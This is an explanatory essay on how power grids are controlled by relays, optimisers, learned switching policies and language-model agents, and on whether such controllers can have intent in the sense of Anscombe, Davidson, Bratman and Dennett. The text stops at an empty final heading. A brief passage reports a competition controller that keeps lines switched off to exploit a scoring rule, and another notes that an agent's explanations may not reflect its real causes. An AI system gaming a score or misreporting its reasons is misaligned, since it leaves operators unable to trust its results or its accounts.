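# Whether an autonomous grid controller can have intent, and what separates a tool from an actor in critical infrastructure

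## How a power grid is controlled and where AI takes part

A grid controller is a device or program that turns measurements of an electricity grid into actions on it. It can be anything from a simple relay to an agent that runs on a large language model. An autonomous controller acts without waiting for a person to approve each action. Occasionally a controller does what its settings or training led it to do but produces a result nobody wanted, such as leaving a district without power while a spare generator stood ready. People then ask whether the controller meant to do it, and whether it was a tool that somebody set up badly or an actor, meaning something to which the outcome can be attributed and which might have to answer for it. Philosophers have long written about intention, computer scientists have more recently proposed formal tests for it, and courts attach consequences to it.

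Grid companies, the organisations that run grids or parts of them, have let machines act alone for decades. Their reasons are mostly physical.

### Frequency and line limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. A mismatch appears first in the frequency. In most grids, much of the power still comes from heavy rotating machines that turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the machines' rotation, and they all slow down together. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Equipment tolerates only small changes in either direction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, tied reliable operation to holding frequency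 "within narrow bounds around a scheduled value" in its case for a balancing standard that its board approved in 2013.

When a grid suddenly loses supply, its frequency can fall too fast for a system operator, the authorised person in the control room, to act in time. If the lost supply equals a share $p$ of the rated capacity of the grid's spinning machines, frequency at first falls by about $f_0\,p/(2H)$ hertz per second. Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the machines could deliver their full rated output from their motion alone. For a severe loss of $p = 0.1$ on a 50-hertz grid with $H = 4$, frequency falls by 0.625 hertz per second. If nothing responds, after 1.6 seconds it reaches 49 hertz, the level at which relays in continental Europe start to cut customers off. Power plants respond automatically. The German university FAU (2025) noted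 after that year's blackout in Spain and Portugal that European rules require this first response to begin within 2 seconds and arrive in full within 30 seconds.

That blackout, on 28 April 2025, is the best recent record of how little time people can have to respond. The trade publication Digital Substation reported that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all electricity demand in Spain (25,638 megawatts) and Portugal (5,900 megawatts). The decisive part took only seconds. According to Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, voltage in the south of Spain rose sharply between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21, generators tripped one after another, and the peninsula began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe's grid at 12:33:19.

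Transmission lines also have limits, and these usually leave more time to respond. A line that carries too much power overheats and can sag dangerously close to the ground (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Heating takes minutes, so a person can often deal with a moderate overload, but protective equipment will disconnect the line at once if the overload is large.

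Power spreads over all available paths according to physics, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When a line disconnects, its flow moves to the others. Engineers use a standard formula to estimate the new flow on each remaining line, adding its old flow to a fixed factor times the flow that the lost line was carrying. Suppose line A is carrying 200 megawatts when it disconnects, and the factor for line B is 0.4. Line B gains 80 megawatts. If it was already carrying 150, it now carries 230, which is above its limit of 200, so it may trip too and shift its flow onto other lines. But the factor can also be negative, which means that disconnecting one line can relieve another. Operators can therefore switch lines off to control a grid, although doing so can also bring it down.

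### Four controllers

Controller 1 is an under-frequency relay. Its only input is the local grid frequency, and its only action is to open a breaker, which cuts off the customers behind it. Its whole policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, is to open the breaker if frequency stays below a threshold for a set fraction of a second. Engineers at the grid company choose the threshold, within regional rules, so that relays disconnect blocks of customers in steps until supply and demand balance again. The purpose is in the engineers' plan, and nothing inside the relay represents a blackout or a customer.

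The Iberian blackout showed the gap between the plan and the rule. Relays automatically disconnected customers in both countries, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that this could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was excess voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, summarises the final investigation, which found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because it lightens the load on the lines. The relays still disconnected them because their rule did not take voltage into account.

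Controller 2 sets the output of power plants, and it has two layers. The fast layer is automatic generation control, which repeatedly computes how far an area is from balance. In its North American form, with a small correction for meter error left out, the formula is

$$\text{ACE} = (\text{actual exports} - \text{scheduled exports}) - 10B\,(\text{actual frequency} - \text{scheduled frequency}),$$

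where ACE is the area control error and $B$, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, describes how strongly the area should respond to frequency. If exports run 40 megawatts below schedule, frequency is 0.02 hertz low and $B$ is −50, the error is −40 − 10 = −50 megawatts, and the controller raises generation to close it. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005), since revised, required companies to run this control continuously, to compute the error at least every six seconds, and to fall back on manual control if the system failed. So here too the machine was the normal case and the person the reserve.

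The slow layer is an optimiser. Every few minutes it takes in demand forecasts, the costs and limits of each plant, and the limits of the lines, and computes the cheapest set of plant outputs that respects all the limits. Somebody at the grid company or the market authority wrote down its objective, which is the quantity it minimises. Sometimes no solution respects every limit, so people also set a penalty by hand for breaking each one. For a recent research controller, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) gave line overloads by far the largest penalty and changes in plant output a small one, and penalised relaxing a security limit slightly less than wasting renewable power. The relative sizes of these penalties determine the controller's priorities, so an error in one of them could change the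 order.

The third controller reroutes power by switching, using a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated grid and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is at most one. When $\gamma$ is below one, later rewards count for less. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes a version built and tested in simulation. This controller receives the loading of every line, the voltages, the current layout of connections and the waiting times before it may switch the same equipment again. It stays idle until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold. Then it can connect or disconnect a line, or change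 which elements share a connecting bar inside a substation, which can split the substation into two electrically separate points.

Switching attracts researchers because it costs almost nothing, while paying power plants to change their output is expensive. But there are far too many switching options to search exhaustively. On a test network of only 36 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy had 66,978 actions to choose from. Their controller earned 94.6% as much reward as a method that simulates every candidate action one step ahead, and it took about 1/200 of the time.

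It is less clear who set the objective of such a controller than who set the optimiser's. The designers wrote the reward, but training produced the policy, and the designers generally have to run the policy to learn what it will do in an unfamiliar state.

Controller 4 is a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model (a system trained to continue text) interprets a situation, calls other software and acts on the results. It can take in almost any text or data, including alarms, operating procedures, weather forecasts and a request typed by the system operator. Its actions depend on the software its builders connect to it. In *GridMind* (2025), the agent plans in language and leaves every quantitative step to conventional solvers. One of its component agents simulates the loss of each grid element in turn, runs a power-flow calculation, and reports which losses would cause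 an overload.

This division of labour has become close to a standard design principle, because language models can produce a schedule that violates the laws of physics and present it as fluently as a correct one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model interpret, plan and explain, that a trusted tool compute, and that a separate check be applied before a person receives the result. The paper's GridDebugAgent can change generation, reduce customers' load and switch lines in a simulated grid. It repaired 17 of 39 faulty cases and cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3%, which is useful for a diagnostic aid but not reliable enough for controlling live breakers. *Grid-Agent* (2025) adds a protected test environment and automatic reversal of failed actions, and was also tested on standard test networks.

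Several parties set the objective of controller 4. A technology company trained the language model and shaped its general behaviour, engineers wrote the agent's standing instructions and chose its tools, and the system operator supplies the current task. Much of the objective is therefore text that is open to interpretation, whereas the optimiser's objective is a formula.

### What is in use, on trial and still research

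In 2024 NERC distinguished three modes of using AI to run a grid. In decision support, software supplies forecasts, warnings or rankings, and a person works out what to do. A co-pilot proposes a particular action, which a person accepts or rejects. In active control, the software acts, and people at most supervise and override it. The mode depends more on how people set up and oversee a program than on the program itself. The same language-model agent moves from co-pilot to active control when an engineer gives it permission to send commands, without any change to the model.

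Controllers 1 and 2 have been used for active control since long before anyone discussed them as AI. So when the US Department of Energy judged in 2024 that autonomous control was unlikely soon, it was referring to newer systems that learn their policies or reason in language. AI has changed a great deal in the two years since.

Forecasting is the most settled use of AI in power grids. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid company for most of Texas, argues for using machine learning to predict wind, sunshine and demand, and for systems that give recommendations to people in the control room. By October 2026, uses had grown to include deciding which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). The obstacles Wilden reported were uneven results and the lack of an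 audit trail. One expert told Wilden that most power companies would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. Anyone investigating why a controller acted will need that record.

Language-model agents are in daily use at at least one grid operator, the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid. They review requests for planned outages, which take a line or a plant out of service for maintenance. More than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day, and reviewing a day's outages used to take around 40 hours of analysts' time. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a set of cooperating agents now reviews the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and cites its evidence, and human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which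 built the software, so the performance figures deserve some caution. Outside reporting is consistent with the deployment itself. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* described staff testing four agents one by one in July 2025, out of concern that they would invent facts, and aiming to combine them by December.

None of these uses of AI switches grid equipment. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, uses an AI tool to check applications from new power plants for missing documents. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," PJM's chief strategy officer said in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

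AI systems now being tested come closer to controlling the grid. The California ISO is testing large forecasting models against older statistical methods for predicting how much spare capacity each area will have. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) cites a 2024 conference paper on GridOptions, a tool that plans switching a day ahead to relieve congestion on a real grid. People have ample time to check a plan made a day ahead, far more than they would have with a controller that must act within five minutes.

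Real-time switching by controller 3 still happens only in simulation. The main test bed is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid company RTE began in 2019. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 edition with a controller that uses no learned policy. It generates candidate actions, simulates each for ten minutes ahead and applies the best. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a network with 118 connection points and ran fast enough for real-time use. The other 19 ended early, in the simulator's equivalent of losing control of the grid. The score slightly overstates the controller's ability. One of its policies keeps a chosen line in each region switched off, because the competition's rules cancel a simulated attack wherever an attackable line is already out. Real storms and sabotage would not be cancelled this way, so any points that policy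 adds would not carry over to a real grid.

Controller 4 is also at the research stage when it does more than advise. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) counted at least five agent systems for grid operation and planning, some of them purely advisory. Argonne National Laboratory's feature story *GridMind* presents the system described above as a "reasoning co-pilot" that does not replace system operators. Argonne is part of the Department of Energy, which was sceptical in 2024, and GridMind now belongs to the department's Genesis Mission, a national AI research programme. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the mission also funds tools to manage grid operations and support system operators in real time.

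The department's forecast has held so far. None of these accounts describes a learned controller or a language-model agent that opens breakers on a live transmission grid without a person's approval. The forecast has held partly because grid companies have chosen not to allow this, a choice that can change faster than a technical limit.

### A worked case

The following invented case is small enough to check by hand, and the dispute over it does not depend on any detail of a real grid.

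A controller correctly predicts that a line will exceed its limit by 30 megawatts for one hour. It has three options. It can start a reserve generator on the far side of the line, which costs 6,000 in any currency. It can accept the overload, for which its settings assign a penalty of 20,000. Or it can disconnect a district that draws 30 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 25,000 American homes. The settings assign a penalty of 150 for each megawatt-hour that customers lose, so disconnecting the district for the hour incurs a penalty of 30 × 150 = 4,500.

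The controller's objective is to make total cost as small as possible. It disconnects the district.

The engineers had meant the penalty to be 15,000 per megawatt-hour, a hundred times the figure in the settings.

| Option | Cost with the penalty as entered | Cost with the penalty as meant |
|---|---|---|
| Start the reserve generator | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Disconnect the district | 4,500 | 450,000 |
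| Do nothing | 20,000 | 20,000 |

No sensor failed and the software contained no fault. The same program would have started the generator if it had been given the intended penalty, or any penalty above 200 per megawatt-hour, since 30 × 200 is 6,000, the price of the generator. The simplest controller for this case is the optimiser of controller 2, which computes three costs and issues the order with the lowest. A learned policy could issue the same order after training on a reward that contained the wrong penalty, and a language-model agent could do so after reading that penalty in a table of costs. In each version the district loses power for an hour, and the controller's accounts show a saving of 1,500.

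## What an intention is, and how it differs from a goal

The controller in the worked case chose to open the district's breaker because that was its cheapest option, so the opening was no accident. But leaving homes without power was not one of the program's goals. People who disagree about whether it meant to cut off the district can therefore each point to something true. "Meaning to" do something covers several conditions that usually occur together in people but can occur separately in machines.

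### Three uses of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with three things called intention: intentional action, the intention with which someone acts, and intention for the future. A system operator who opens a breaker on purpose opens it intentionally. If she does so to let a repair crew work safely, protecting the crew is the further intention with which she acts. If she decides at nine in the morning to open it at noon, she has an intention for the future, though she has done nothing yet. One can exist without the others. The crew may cancel, so that she never acts on her noon intention, and someone who idly drums her fingers on the desk may do it intentionally with no further aim.

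The distinction affects what an investigator should look for in a machine. Whether a controller did something intentionally depends on what produced the action, while whether it intends to do something later depends on whether it now has a state that will steer what it does then. A controller could meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Intentionality, in philosophy, means being about something, which is different from intent. A belief that a line is overloaded has intentionality, and so does a map of the network, although a map intends nothing. Some papers use "intentionality" to mean intent, including *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022). A number inside a controller may well be about the grid's frequency, but it does not follow that the controller intends anything.

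### Acting for a reason

Much of the modern debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defined intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, namely the sense that requests a reason for acting. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a why-question, but with a cause rather than a reason. Someone who says "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. Someone who says "For no particular reason" accepts the question, so the action still counts as intentional.

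An action has many descriptions, and a person may know what she is doing under some of them but not others. Anscombe's example is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which refills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he would say he is pumping; if asked why he is pumping, that he is filling the tank; and if asked why he is filling it, that he is poisoning the people. Each answer gives his intention in the action that the question describes, and the last gives the intention with which he does all of it. Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention* that the questions bring out these descriptions in the reverse of the order in which the man would reason from his end to his means.

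Anscombe denied that when we call an action intentional, we are referring to some extra feature it has at the time. An investigator who followed her would not search a controller's memory for a stored intention. O’Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social". It begins with one person asking another why they are acting, which makes it awkward to apply to things that cannot answer. But Anscombe also discussed intention in animals. A cat stalking a bird cannot say why it is crouching, but the answer is obvious.

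If "I did not know I was doing that" defeats the question, then people must know what they are intentionally doing. The usual objection uses an example from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be intentionally making all ten without knowing whether the marks are reaching the last sheet. Anscombe's defenders reply that he does know he is making ten copies, because a person can be in the middle of doing something that has not yet worked. This reply is plausible for copying, where he can go over the faint sheets again, but less plausible for a single attempt that either succeeds or fails.

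In a 1963 essay, the first in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude may be a lifelong principle or a passing whim. Davidson called the attitude and belief together the primary reason, and held that it causes the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under different descriptions, but his reason explains only why he flipped the switch.

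Davidson had a good argument for including causes in an account of intention. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The system operator who disconnects a power plant might have both a sound safety reason to do so and a grudge against its manager. Either could explain her action, so to say which one she acted on, we need to know which one caused her to act.

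But Davidson himself showed that causation alone is not enough to make a movement intentional. Suppose a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Some later philosophers require that the person's attitudes keep guiding the movement as it happens, which rules out the climber's case, while others think the problem is hopeless.

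Deviant causal chains can occur in machines too. Suppose a controller works out that disconnecting a district is the cheapest option, but the long calculation crashes the device, and its fail-safe setting then opens that district's breaker. The calculation caused the selected outcome, but the controller never carried out its choice. An engineer can say what went wrong because the design specifies the proper route, in which the optimiser sends a command to the breaker. The route inside a trained neural network was never specified, so Davidson's difficulty applies fully there.

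### Goals, plans and commitments

Davidson's early account did not cover the system operator at nine in the morning, because there was no action yet for her reasons to cause. He later considered this a serious gap. In a later essay, he wrote that a man may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or ever picking up a hammer. Davidson had at first treated acting with an intention as the basic notion, but he eventually decided that intending was more basic.

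Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, built his theory on this case. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argued that people are planning creatures, that an intention is typically part of a plan, and that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. His example also shows how an intention differs from a goal. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be a mistake to intend both.

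Goals behave like those desires. A system operator wants cheap power, lightly loaded lines and low emissions, and these conflict constantly. Once she has settled on taking a line out of service at noon, she has to arrange for a spare generator to be running by then, since an intention sets off reasoning about means. She can't approve a second outage that would make the first one dangerous, because her intentions have to be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. She also doesn't reopen the question each time the price of power changes. In a later book, Bratman justified these demands on practical grounds by arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want over time, because they can commit themselves while there is still time to think and can coordinate with others.

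A controller's objective is closer to a goal than to an intention. It ranks the options but does not by itself select one, and it does not limit what the controller may do an hour later.

Bratman also argued that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do that thing. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked and that hitting both targets is impossible, but trying for both improves the chance of hitting one. If the player hits target 1 through skill, in just the way they were trying to, they hit it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by the same reasoning the player must also have intended to hit target 2. Holding two intentions known to be incompatible would be irrational, yet the player's strategy is sensible. Bratman concluded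 that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that thing, and the player may have intended only to try.

Hugh McCann objected that this view multiplies states that resemble intentions, since it gives the player a kind of aim that is not quite an intention. A related worry is why an unplanned action should involve any intention if intentions are plans. An operator who hears a shout and hits the emergency switch acts intentionally without having planned to.

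Computer scientists applied Bratman's theory directly. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed the reasoning part of an artificial agent whose existing plans limit how much further thinking it does. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, presented a formal logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI) that gives intentions the same standing as beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that a BDI system for air-traffic management was being tested at Sydney airport.

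A typical program of this kind keeps three stores. Its "beliefs" are records of how things stand, its "desires" are states it should bring about, and its "intentions" are plans it has adopted but not finished. In each cycle, it reads new events, looks for a plan that would serve one of its desires in the current circumstances, adopts that plan, and performs the next step. It drops a plan once it has succeeded or become impossible. A version for the grid might hold the belief that line 4 is out, the desire that the hospital has power, and the intention to open switch A and then close switch B. If a slightly better route turns up after switch A has opened, a program set to complete the plans it adopts still finishes the original one.

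The third store's label doesn't show whether the program has intentions. An engineer could rename the store "queue" and the program would run exactly as before. Its behaviour would change if the store no longer influenced later steps, because the program would then weigh everything afresh in each cycle. On Bratman's theory that influence is what matters, and these programs have a fair amount of it. Their commitments persist, lead the program to look for ways to carry them out, and exclude rival options. It is a further question whether having something that plays the role of an intention is enough for having an intention. Daniel Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when doing so predicts what the system will do.

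### Means, ends and side effects

People are often held responsible for results they were not aiming at. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished directly intentional consequences from obliquely intentional ones. A person directly intends a result if she acts in order to bring it about, whether as her end or as a means to it. She obliquely intends a result if she is not aiming at it but knows that it is practically certain to follow.

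Philosophers usually explain the difference with an example of two bombers, in a version that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits to Bratman. Both want to weaken the enemy and help win the war. Terror Bomber plans to terrorise the population by bombing a school and killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also kill the children in the school next door. Suppose that, unknown to either pilot, a teacher has already led the children to safety. Strategic Bomber's plan has still worked, but Terror Bomber's has failed, and he has a reason to try again. The legal philosopher Antony Duff made this into a test, which Ashton and Franklin quote: agents intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it.

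Many people judge Terror Bomber more harshly, and the doctrine of double effect is meant to justify that judgment. It holds that causing harm as a means is sometimes worse than causing equal harm as a foreseen side effect. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the standard story leaves too much open about the two pilots' minds and circumstances, so we may be judging them differently because of details we filled in ourselves. If he is right, the doctrine loses some of its support, but the pilots still differ in what they intend.

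The example relies on the rule that whoever intends an end and chooses a means to it also intends the means. Terror Bomber therefore can't claim that he intended only victory. Bratman treats the rule as a demand of rationality, which a person can satisfy by giving up the end instead of adopting the means. Once someone has taken the means in order to reach the end, they can no longer satisfy it that way. Ashton and Franklin extend the rule to software. If a recommender system maximises the time people spend on it, and can do so only by changing their tastes, on this view it may intend to change their tastes.

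Suppose one grid controller disconnects a district because removing its 30 megawatts of load will relieve an overloaded line. Another controller opens a different line to redirect the flow, and correctly predicts that a district fed only by that line will lose power. The district loses power in both cases, but the first controller uses the outage as a means, while for the second it is a side effect. The second controller's plan would have worked just as well if the district had had another supply.

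The worked case is an example of the controller that needed to remove the 30 megawatts. If that controller intended anything, it directly intended to remove the district's demand. Whether it also intended the homes to lose power is less clear. If every home had switched to a battery at the crucial moment, the line would still have been relieved and the action would have succeeded. The settings also penalized lost supply, though far too lightly. Described this finely, the loss of power to the homes is a side effect. But the same reasoning would excuse Terror Bomber, who strictly needs only that the population believe the children are dead. Most people reject that excuse as hair-splitting, but philosophers have not agreed on how to explain what is wrong with it, a difficulty they call the problem of closeness.

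We at least have a record of what the controller represented. It had a figure for the megawatt-hours that customers would lose, but nothing for effects such as a cold house or a stopped ventilator. Oblique intent requires knowledge of the outcome, so at most it covers the lost supply, not what the loss did to people.

### How the four controllers compare

Much of the disagreement over machines comes down to four conditions, and the controllers meet them in different combinations.

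| Controller | Stored objective | Model of consequences | Plan that persists | Can give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Under-frequency relay | No, only a threshold | No | No | No |
| 2. Optimiser for power plants | Yes, a formula | Yes, equations for the grid | Partly | No, but engineers can reconstruct them |
| 3. Trained switching policy | During training, often not afterwards | None written down | None written down | No |
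| 4. Language-model agent | Yes, as text | Yes, through the software it calls | For as long as it keeps its notes | It produces answers, which may not be the real causes |

The relay is the easy case. A drop in frequency below the threshold causes it to open the breaker, but it was the engineers who had a reason for choosing that threshold. The relay opens the breaker whether or not that helps, as the Iberian blackout showed. Automatic generation control is only slightly more sophisticated, because it has a target but reacts to the present error without predicting anything.

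The optimiser comes close to fitting Davidson's description. Its penalties take the place of the favourable attitude and its predictions take the place of the belief. Together they cause the order, by a route that engineers designed for the purpose. Anscombe's chain of descriptions also fits, since the optimiser opened the breaker to remove 30 megawatts, removed them to relieve the line, and relieved the line to avoid a penalty of 20,000. Davidson would probably have rejected the comparison, because he thought that attributing beliefs and desires to someone means finding them broadly rational, and a table of penalties provides very little basis for that judgement.

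Bratman's theory fits the optimiser less well, because the optimiser solves its problem again every few minutes and is not committed to its last answer. A partial exception is that many grid companies run a longer calculation the day before to decide which slow-starting plants will be on, and later runs treat most of those decisions as fixed. Those decisions are commitments of a sort, because they limit later choices and persist when prices change, although people decided that they should.

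The accounts of intention disagree most about the trained policy. Many such policies are model-free, meaning they learn without a model of how the grid responds. In operation, such a policy does not make a plan or compare possible futures. On a strict reading of Bratman, it therefore has no intentions about later steps, even when its actions form a sequence that looks planned.

Ashton and Franklin argue that such a policy can nevertheless have intent. They use another of Duff's definitions, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. In the policy's case, the reward takes the place of wanting, and the belief is replaced by training, which made actions that led to reward more likely. The finished policy acts as it does because of that training. They compare this to habit, since an experienced driver brakes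 without deliberating and we still say that she braked intentionally.

Belief is the weak point, and they concede that they may be stretching the word. A model-free policy has no explicit estimate of what its action will do to the grid. They suggest that such a policy counts as intentional only when considered together with its training environment. That makes intent depend partly on the past, so two identical policies could differ in intent because they had different histories.

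Suppose engineers in the worked case notice the wrong penalty and correct it from 150 to 15,000. The next time the optimiser runs, it starts the generator. A policy trained with the wrong penalty goes on disconnecting the district until somebody retrains it, because the penalty is used only during training. On Davidson's account this is a serious failing, since a person who acts for a reason will normally stop when the reason goes. The trained policy is more like a habit, except that a driver can break a habit once she sees that it has become dangerous, and the policy cannot revise itself.

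Two qualifications apply. First, some trained controllers learn to estimate the future reward from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. These controllers have something closer to an expectation, which can turn out to be wrong, and Ashton and Franklin suggest testing for intent on that basis. Second, "model-free" describes only how engineers trained the policy. A large network might have learned to compute something that works as a forecast or even a plan, and the fact that no engineer wrote one doesn't rule this out.

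Anscombe can be read either way here. The policy cannot answer "Why?" and does not know what it is doing, which counts against it. But a cat cannot answer "Why?" either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, in a separate entry, that a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire does not, while a long tradition reserves intentional action proper for humans. The trained policy seems closer to the cat than to the fire, provided that its actions really vary with what would relieve the grid. However, the cat changes course when the bird moves, and the policy may not adapt in this way under conditions unlike its training.

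A language-model agent, by contrast, can write out a plan, keep to it through a long task, call a solver to predict the effects of each step, and answer when the system operator asks why it proposed opening a line. Anscombe did not think that giving suitable answers was enough to pass her test. If it were, the agent would pass more easily than many people do. Her man at the pump might know that the water is poisoned but say that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She asked whether a person can settle what he intends just by what he says.

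Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it is especially important for an agent trained to produce plausible text. If asked why it disconnected the district, the agent may cite the table of costs. The costs would be a reason that fits the action, but the agent might have composed this explanation afterwards, and the order to disconnect might have come from a phrase in the standing instructions or a pattern in the model's training. The agent acted because of the costs only if they produced the order, and its explanation alone cannot establish that.

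## Whether a machine's intent is a fact about it or a way of describing it

An engineer can predict what the optimiser in the worked case will do without following its arithmetic. She can look at the penalties, work out what order someone who cared only about keeping them low would give, and expect the optimiser to give the same order. She will nearly always be right. Philosophers disagree about what her success shows. The optimiser may really aim to keep the penalties low, as people aim at things, or "aim" may be a convenient word for describing a machine that has no aims.

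### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

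The design stance is enough to predict what an under-frequency relay will do. A technician can read the threshold from the settings and know when the breaker will open. The intentional stance works less well, because someone who assumed the relay wanted to save the grid would have expected it not to disconnect customers during the Iberian blackout, when doing so tended to raise the already high voltage. Attributing a narrower desire to the relay, to open the breaker whenever frequency is low, only restates the setting.

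The optimiser is different, because an observer who knows the costs and the line limits can predict its orders without following its huge number of arithmetic steps. She can also tell that a new solver using another method would still order the district disconnected as long as the penalty stayed at 150, which a record of those steps would not show.

Dennett imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares, without thinking of him as wanting anything. He argued that they would still miss a real pattern in the world if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He therefore did not regard beliefs and desires as useful fictions. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works doesn't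 depend on her. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that being a believer requires nothing more.

### The thermostat

Dennett himself raised the objection that this seems to make everything a believer, even the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. He replied that we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance gave us no predictive power. But the stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess programs will do.

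The idea that a thermostat has beliefs is harder to dismiss, because a thermostat does something. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, credited a simple thermostat with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

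McCarthy held that the beliefs on such a list should be consistent and come from observation or inference, and that the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two lists account for the behaviour equally well, the shorter is better, so a stone has no beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was making the claim "partly as a provocation". But he also gave a practical example from his house, where the upstairs had grown too hot. He asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither did; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Engineers investigating a grid controller could use the same distinction between a false belief and a failed attempt.

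Beliefs and a goal are not enough for an intention. McCarthy suggested that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and could do otherwise. The thermostat does not meet this test because none of its three beliefs is about its own actions. The optimiser comes closer because it compares three actions before it orders one.

Dennett accepted the thermostat as a believer, though of the most basic kind. Its states are barely about temperature, since with a different sensor and switch the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers give it more ways to sense the room and act on it, it will suit fewer other jobs. Dennett saw no point in this progression at which real belief begins. The relay is close to the thermostat, and the optimiser is some way further along because it contains equations for every line of one particular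 network and would be useless anywhere else.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett looked for a firmer boundary. He considered an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism covers just those cases, so "it wants food" unifies facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. In a thermostat, one mechanism does cover all the cases, so saying that it wants something adds no unity. The relay fails this test for the same reason. A learned switching policy might pass if it relieves overloaded lines through many different sequences of actions that have nothing in common except that they work. The optimiser is harder to classify, because a single procedure produces all its orders, but that procedure is itself a search for the cheapest outcome.

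### Original and derived intentionality

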